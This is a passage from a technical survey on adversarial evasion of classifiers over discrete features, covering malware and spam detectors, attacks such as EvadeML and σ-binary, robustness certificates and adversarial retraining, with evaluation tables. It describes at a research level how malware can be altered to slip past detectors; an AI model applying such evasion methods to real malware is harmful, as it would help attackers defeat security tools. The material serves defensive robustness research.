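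Their simplest defence replaces each group with one feature that is on if any member of the group is present. Swapping one member for another then leaves that feature unchanged, as with the combined function count in ERDALT. This defence often beat two earlier game-theoretic methods on the Enron emails but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. A second defence, which computes the attackers' best responses during training with an integer program, did better on all three datasets and used more features when the attackers were allowed more queries. These attackers were weak, however, with only 5 or 10 queries each in the main comparison, while Lowd and Meek's attack needed thousands.

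### Feature vectors that match no real file

An attack on feature vectors may find a feature vector that no working file produces. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. Adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so an attacker cannot add an object and also reduce the file size without changing something else.

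For the same cost function, finding the best vector is a relaxation of the attacker's real problem, which is to find the best working file. The cost of the best vector is therefore a lower bound on the cost of the best working file, and a certificate that no vector within a budget evades the classifier also covers every file within that budget. But distance between vectors may be a poor measure of a malware author's effort. Tong and colleagues point out that inserting no-op instructions can change the features a lot without affecting what the program does, while removing one tag can disable the program.

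Requiring the modified file to still work also makes candidates harder to check. Without this requirement, evasion is in NP because a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, as described in the first section. But no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same, so an attacker has to run each candidate in a test environment or use only changes known to be safe.

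There may also be no working evasion. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that a detector may flag every variant that preserves a program's behaviour, and concludes that no algorithm can guarantee an evasion for every detector and every malicious program. For example, no evasion exists when a monotone detector flags a program and the attacker can only add features.

Tong and colleagues tested whether training a detector against attacks on feature vectors also protects it from attacks on real files. They used two PDF detectors based on file structure, SL2013 and Hidost, and two versions of PDFRate, which is based on file content. They retrained each detector on evasions found by coordinate greedy search over feature vectors. Then they attacked it with EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps parts of real PDF files and runs each result in an isolated environment to see whether it still behaves maliciously.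 The table gives the share of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML's files | Retrained on vectors | Retrained on vectors, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013, 6,087 on/off features | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost, 961 on/off features | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, 135 numerical features | 2% | 96% | 100% | not defined |
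| PDFRate, 135 on/off features | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Conserved features are those that an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious behaviour, such as the part of the file structure that holds a script. Tong and colleagues identified 8 in SL2013, 7 in Hidost and 4 in the on/off version of PDFRate. In the last column, the simulated attacker could not change them. This probably helped because an unrestricted attacker can evade by deleting the malicious part, and training on the result trains the detector to classify a harmless file as malicious.

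Ordinary feature selection doesn't reliably find conserved features. When Tong and colleagues trained a sparse linear model to keep 8 of SL2013's features, only 3 of those 8 were conserved. A detector that used only SL2013's conserved features withstood EvadeML completely, but it made too many errors on ordinary files to be practical.

Retraining on vectors also protected against attacks that the detector hadn't seen. MalGAN, a neural network that only adds features, had a 100% evasion rate against most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML's files, but 0% against those retrained on vectors with conserved features fixed. Another attack disguised the names that PDFRate's conserved features depend on. It always evaded a detector that used only those features, but evaded the retrained one for 2% of files.

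### Searching only among changes that work

Recent attacks avoid impossible feature vectors by searching over combinations of changes that preserve the program's behaviour and have known effects on its features. Kulynych and colleagues' graph of permitted changes can represent this search. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent by trial and error to choose the next change to an Android app's feature vector and to decide when to query the detector. The agent sees only the detector's label, and it skips any change that would add nothing or conflict with an earlier one.

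McFadden and colleagues gave every attack the same list of changes, as Yoo and colleagues did for text. The learned strategy evaded detectors more often and with fewer queries than earlier attacks. Training detectors against it made them more robust, but they lost some of that protection when the attacker could also make changes that weren't on the training list.

Changes that keep a program working usually come in bundles, because one piece of added code can switch on many features at once. This makes optimal evasion hard even when the classifier is linear and all changes count equally. Suppose every added feature lowers the score by 1 and bundles can share features. Finding the fewest bundles that lower the score enough to evade the classifier is then the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Sorting the bundles by how much each lowers the score fails because a bundle lowers it less if the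 attacker has already added some of its features.

Because the returns diminish, a greedy attack with a fixed number of bundles is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the largest possible fall in the score, provided that no bundle contains a feature that raises it. If some do, adding a bundle can raise the score overall, and the guarantee no longer holds.

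## How can one tell how far an approximate attack is from the best one?

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimal evasion cost, so judging how close it is to the best attack also requires a lower bound. The fractional solution provides one for a linear classifier, such as the 6.8 in the three-flip example, and the clique method provides one for tree ensembles. Exact solvers can handle only neural networks of modest size, so researchers have developed certificates that need less computation but can fail to certify an input that is in fact robust.

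### Passing ranges through a network

The simplest certificate, interval bound propagation, replaces each feature and each value the network computes with a range. Each feature starts with the range of values the attacker can give it. For a weighted sum, the lowest possible result combines the low ends of the inputs with positive weights and the high ends of those with negative weights. An activation such as max(0, z) never decreases, so applying it to both ends gives the new range. If the low end of the final score's range is above the threshold, no permitted change evades the classifier.

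The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice, but the ranges can be too wide. Suppose the attacker can flip two features, a and b, and the classifier flags an input if this score is above 0:

0.5 + max(0, a + b) − max(0, a + b − 1).

The first unit ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so the interval lower bound on the score is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to give a certificate. The actual score never falls below 0.5, because the second unit reaches 1 only when the first reaches 2. The bound is loose because it uses each unit's range separately, although both units depend on the same features.

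Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used intervals on networks that label film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could replace every word with one from a short list of similar words, so a typical review had about 10³¹ possible versions. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the interval for each number covers its values for all the permitted replacements.

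They also trained networks to have narrow ranges by minimising a mix of the ordinary loss and an upper bound on the loss under the worst replacements. The table compares a convolutional network trained in three ways. The attack was a genetic algorithm with 60 texts and 40 rounds. For "random replacements", the training data included four randomly altered copies of each review.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
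|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random replacements | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Accuracy under the best possible attack lies between the two figures in each row. For the certified network, the figures differ by less than one percentage point, so the genetic attack was almost optimal. The gaps were similarly small for the other certified networks, between 1.3 and 2.3 points on film reviews and on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the network trained on random replacements, the gap is 35 points, and it is unclear from the figures whether the attack was weak or the ranges were too wide.

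Certified training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Checking the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the genetic attack on them took over three hours.

Jia and colleagues also considered the grouping defence from the previous section, which treats all interchangeable words as one feature. But chains of similar words can link words with opposite meanings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, one group would have contained 19,122 of them, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

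The ranges widen from layer to layer, which limits the method to shallow networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they become too wide to be useful on BERT.

### Lower bounds from linear programs

Linear programming gives a lower bound without requiring the optimum. In the three-flip example, the score has to fall by 10, and the flips lower it by 9, 5 and 5 at costs of 6, 4 and 4. Choose any price π for one point of score. A set of flips that closes the gap is worth at least 10π, and it can cost less than that only to the extent that some of its flips are worth more than they cost. The cost is therefore at least

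10π − Σ max(0, π·rᵢ − cᵢ),

where rᵢ is the fall in score from flip i and cᵢ is its cost. A price of 0.7 gives a bound of 6.7, and a price of 0.8 gives 6.8, which is the best that the fractional problem allows. Finding the best price is called the dual problem. Since every price gives a valid bound, a program can stop searching at any time and still have a certificate.

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) uses duality for networks that label the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each paper in the graph has on/off features that record which words it contains. The network also uses the words of nearby papers, so an attacker can change a paper's label by flipping features of its neighbours. The attacker can flip at most q features in any one paper and Q in total.

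To get a linear program, Zügner and Günnemann relax the activation max(0, z). If the attacker can move z anywhere between −2 and 3, the relaxed output can take any value from max(0, z) up to the straight line that joins the function's values at −2 and 3. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed output can be as high as 1.2. Units whose input can't change sign need no relaxation, so narrow ranges matter here too. For the first layer, they compute the exact range by adding up the Q largest single-flip effects, with at most q from any one paper.

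They also let the features take fractional values, and wrongly state that this doesn't weaken the bound because the linear program always has an optimal solution with whole-number features. For example, the score max(0, x − 1/2) + max(0, 1/2 − x) is 1/2 at both x = 0 and x = 1, but the linear program can set x to 1/2 and get a score of 0. If the theorem held, the linear program could solve the subset-sum problem in polynomial time, with a·x − t in place of x − 1/2, which is impossible unless P = NP. The certificates are still valid, because fractional features only give the attacker more options, but they can be looser than the theorem implies.

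Computing a bound from one standard choice of dual variables takes about as much work as running the network once per class. Zügner and Günnemann also use the dual solution to choose specific flips, then run the real network on the flipped input. If the label changes, they have found an evasion. Each node is therefore provably robust, provably not robust, or undecided, and the share of undecided nodes shows how far apart the two bounds are. With ordinarily trained networks, Zügner and Günnemann could certify few nodes as robust, even for small budgets. Training against the bound increased the number of robust nodes by up to a factor of four.

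### Voting on randomly flipped copies

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, however deep. The defender randomly flips features in many copies of the input, classifies them and takes the majority label. The certificate applies to this majority vote, not to the original classifier.

Suppose every feature flips with probability 0.2, and the classifier flags 90% of the copies of a message that contains "free". An attacker then deletes "free". The noise treats all other features as before, so the only difference is that "free" now appears in 20% of the copies instead of 80%. Let a be the share of copies that the classifier flags among those with "free", and b the share among those without it. Then:

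- before the change, 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.9
- after the change, the flagged share is 0.2a + 0.8b

The worst case for the defender is a = 1, because the flagged copies are then concentrated where the attacker's change makes copies rarer. This gives b = 0.5, and the flagged share after the change is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the majority still flags the message. The argument doesn't depend on which feature the attacker flips or how the classifier works, so it certifies the label against any flip of one feature.

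If the classifier flags only 85% of the copies, b can be as low as 0.25, and the flagged share can fall to 0.4. The label might still stay the same under every flip, but smoothing can't prove it.

A likelihood ratio gives the same result. One flip makes a noisy copy at most four times as likely (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so it can at most quadruple the share of copies that pass, for example from 10% to 40% or from 15% to 60%. Two flips can multiply that share by at most 16, and three by at most 64. To certify the label, the share must stay below half after the flips, so the majority must start above 87.5% for one flip, 96.9% for two and 99.2% for three.

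The defender has to estimate these shares from a sample, so a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, unlike the interval and dual bounds. If the classifier flags 900 of 1,000 copies, the true share is above 86.7% with 99.9% confidence, which isn't enough to certify one flip. Flagging 9,000 of 10,000 raises that lower bound to 89.0%, which is enough.

Noise strong enough for a useful certificate can ruin the input. At a flip probability of 0.2, a message with 50 of 10,000 listed words would gain about 1,990 random words. Guang-He Lee, Tommi Jaakkola and others worked out exact smoothing certificates for discrete features in 2019. In 2020, Aleksandar Bojchevski, Johannes Klicpera and Stephan Günnemann adapted smoothing to sparse data by using different probabilities for adding and deleting. If the noise deletes each word in the message with probability 0.6 and adds each absent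 word with probability 0.001, a noisy copy has about 20 of the original words and 10 random ones. By the same kind of calculation as above, a majority of about 83% then certifies the label against any one added word, and about 70% against any one deletion.

Smoothing can still reduce accuracy on unaltered text. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER, which smooths by replacing words at random, fell from 96% to 82% accuracy on such text in exchange for some gain in robustness. The random replacements link many words with unrelated meanings.

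*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines noise on categorical features with noise on numerical ones. On the Adult census data, it certified more than 30% of a linear classifier's inputs against L2 changes of up to 1.9 in the numerical features when the categories were fixed. When the attacker could also change two categories, it certified no inputs beyond an L2 change of 0.75.

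### Certificates for malware features

Smoothing with Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every feature, is the standard method for real-valued features. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the majority label's share is at least p, the label cannot change within an L2 distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to Windows programs described by 2,381 features. It divides the features into groups of about 50. In each noisy copy, it sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 to a tenth of the remaining features. In its worked example, the detector flags 90 of 100 copies, which puts the true share above about 78% and gives a radius of 0.23.

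This radius has two problems. The first is that it is too small to cover a single flip of an on/off feature, which is an L2 distance of 1. At that noise level, even a unanimous vote of the 50 copies that Giri and colleagues use gives a radius of only about 0.3. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has the same limitation. Its certified radii for on/off features are at most 0.15, and it leaves a rigorous certificate with discrete noise to future work.

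The other problem is that the formula requires Gaussian noise on every feature, and here only about 8% of the features in each copy receive any. For example, suppose a detector flags a program if one particular feature is above 0.5, and that feature is 0.51 in some program. The detector flags about 76% of the copies, and the formula gives a radius of 0.21. But if the feature is lowered by 0.02, the detector misses about 96% of the copies, so the majority label changes after a move less than a tenth as long as the supposed radius.

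Giri and colleagues' experiments also provide little evidence about the best attack. After a tool rewrote malware without changing its behaviour, the ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of it and the smoothed one 99.86%. When they also disturbed 40% of the feature groups at random, the rates fell to 84.14% and 99.60%, but random disturbance is a much weaker test than a search for the most damaging change.

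Other certificates for malware treat a program as a sequence of bytes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) certifies detectors against an attacker who overwrites or inserts a block of content. Certified accuracy falls as the block grows and reaches zero when the inserted block is as large as the original program.

### Re-testing malware defences

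Without a certificate, researchers can at least repeat an evaluation with a stronger attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did this for eight Android malware detectors, using their σ-binary attack. They argue that earlier evaluations relied on image attacks with crude rounding, few steps and the same settings for every defence. Their attack ran for up to 10,000 steps per app.

Some of the defences add a second detector for inputs that an attacker has altered. In the tests below, the system flags any app that either detector flags, and the attacker knows both detectors.

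| Defence | Evaded with up to 10 flips | Up to 50 flips | Any number | Benign apps flagged, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Second detector only (four designs) | 91.2–97.5% | 100% | 100% | 4.3–10.6% |
| Training on randomly rounded attacks | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 9.6% |
| Training on a mixture, with a second detector | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 10.4% |

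The four designs that only added a second detector were about as easy to evade as the undefended network, and 20 flips were always enough to evade all of them. Training on attacks did help against small changes. The median successful attack took 4 flips against the undefended network and 30 against the one trained on a mixture of attacks.

The defence in the last row, PAD-SMA, had looked much stronger in an earlier evaluation, where it classified more than 83.45% of inputs correctly under each of 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of flips. But Jafari and Shameli-Sendi evaded it for 94.56% of apps. The same attack succeeded for only 3.32% of apps when it ignored the second detector, so the attacker's knowledge also made a large difference.

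A single weak attack can be just as misleading. Against the network trained on a mixture of attacks, a version of PGD that measures changes by L1 distance succeeded for 32.8% of apps, while σ-binary succeeded for 96.6%. A defender who ran only the first attack would have concluded that about two thirds of the malware couldn't get past the detector. σ-binary itself failed to get 5.4% of apps past PAD-SMA, and it may have missed evasions for them.

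### Training against an approximate attack

A defender who trains a classifier to resist evasion wants to minimise the adversarial loss, which is the classifier's loss on benign examples plus its loss on malicious ones after every attacker has made the best possible change. Minimising it is a bilevel problem, because evaluating each candidate classifier requires solving all the attackers' problems first.

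Li and Vorobeychik's retraining method avoids this by repeatedly adding evasions to the training data until the attack produces no new ones. At that point, if the attack is optimal, the training data includes the best response to the final classifier for every malicious example. Suppose the data contains one original message with a loss of 0.1 and three disguised versions with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Training adds up all four losses, for a total of 0.8, but the attacker can send only one of the messages, so the adversarial loss for this message is at most 0.4.

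The training loss is therefore an upper bound on the adversarial loss, and retraining minimises that bound. Li and Vorobeychik state the result as a bound on the lowest adversarial loss that any classifier could achieve, but their proof also shows that the bound holds for the retrained classifier itself, which is more useful. The guarantee no longer holds if the defender removes any of the added examples or reduces their weight to restore the balance between malicious and benign data.

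A heuristic attack may leave the best response out of the training data. If the message above had a fourth disguise with a loss of 2 that the heuristic never found, the training total would still be 0.8 but would no longer be an upper bound. Random restarts make such misses rarer but don't rule them out. Certified training minimises a true upper bound, but that bound can be far too pessimistic, and minimising it can then reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

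The re-tests show how many evasions a heuristic can fail to find. Al-Dujaili and colleagues' network missed 35.0% of the malware in their own test, while σ-binary got 99.5% of apps past the Android detector trained by the same method. The two tests used different data, so not all of the difference comes from the attack.

Li and colleagues compared retraining with solving the bilevel problem as one large integer program. On Enron emails with 30 binary features, retraining achieved nearly the same F1 score under attack in far less time, and both methods did much better than an ordinary SVM. The integer program works only for linear classifiers and could handle only 10 to 30 features, while retraining scaled to thousands.

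The comparison is not fully conclusive. The integer program isn't fully exact, because Li and Vorobeychik replace the malicious emails with 100 typical ones and often approximate the attackers' responses to keep it manageable. Also, 30 features allow only about a billion possible inputs, so a heuristic with a few restarts is much less likely to miss the best attack than it would be with thousands of features.

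For larger problems, no exact solution was available for comparison. Li and colleagues retrained four kinds of classifier on Enron emails with 2,000 binary features, and all became much more robust to simulated attacks. But the simulated attacker used the same kind of search in training and testing, so evasions that this search tends to miss would have been missing from both.
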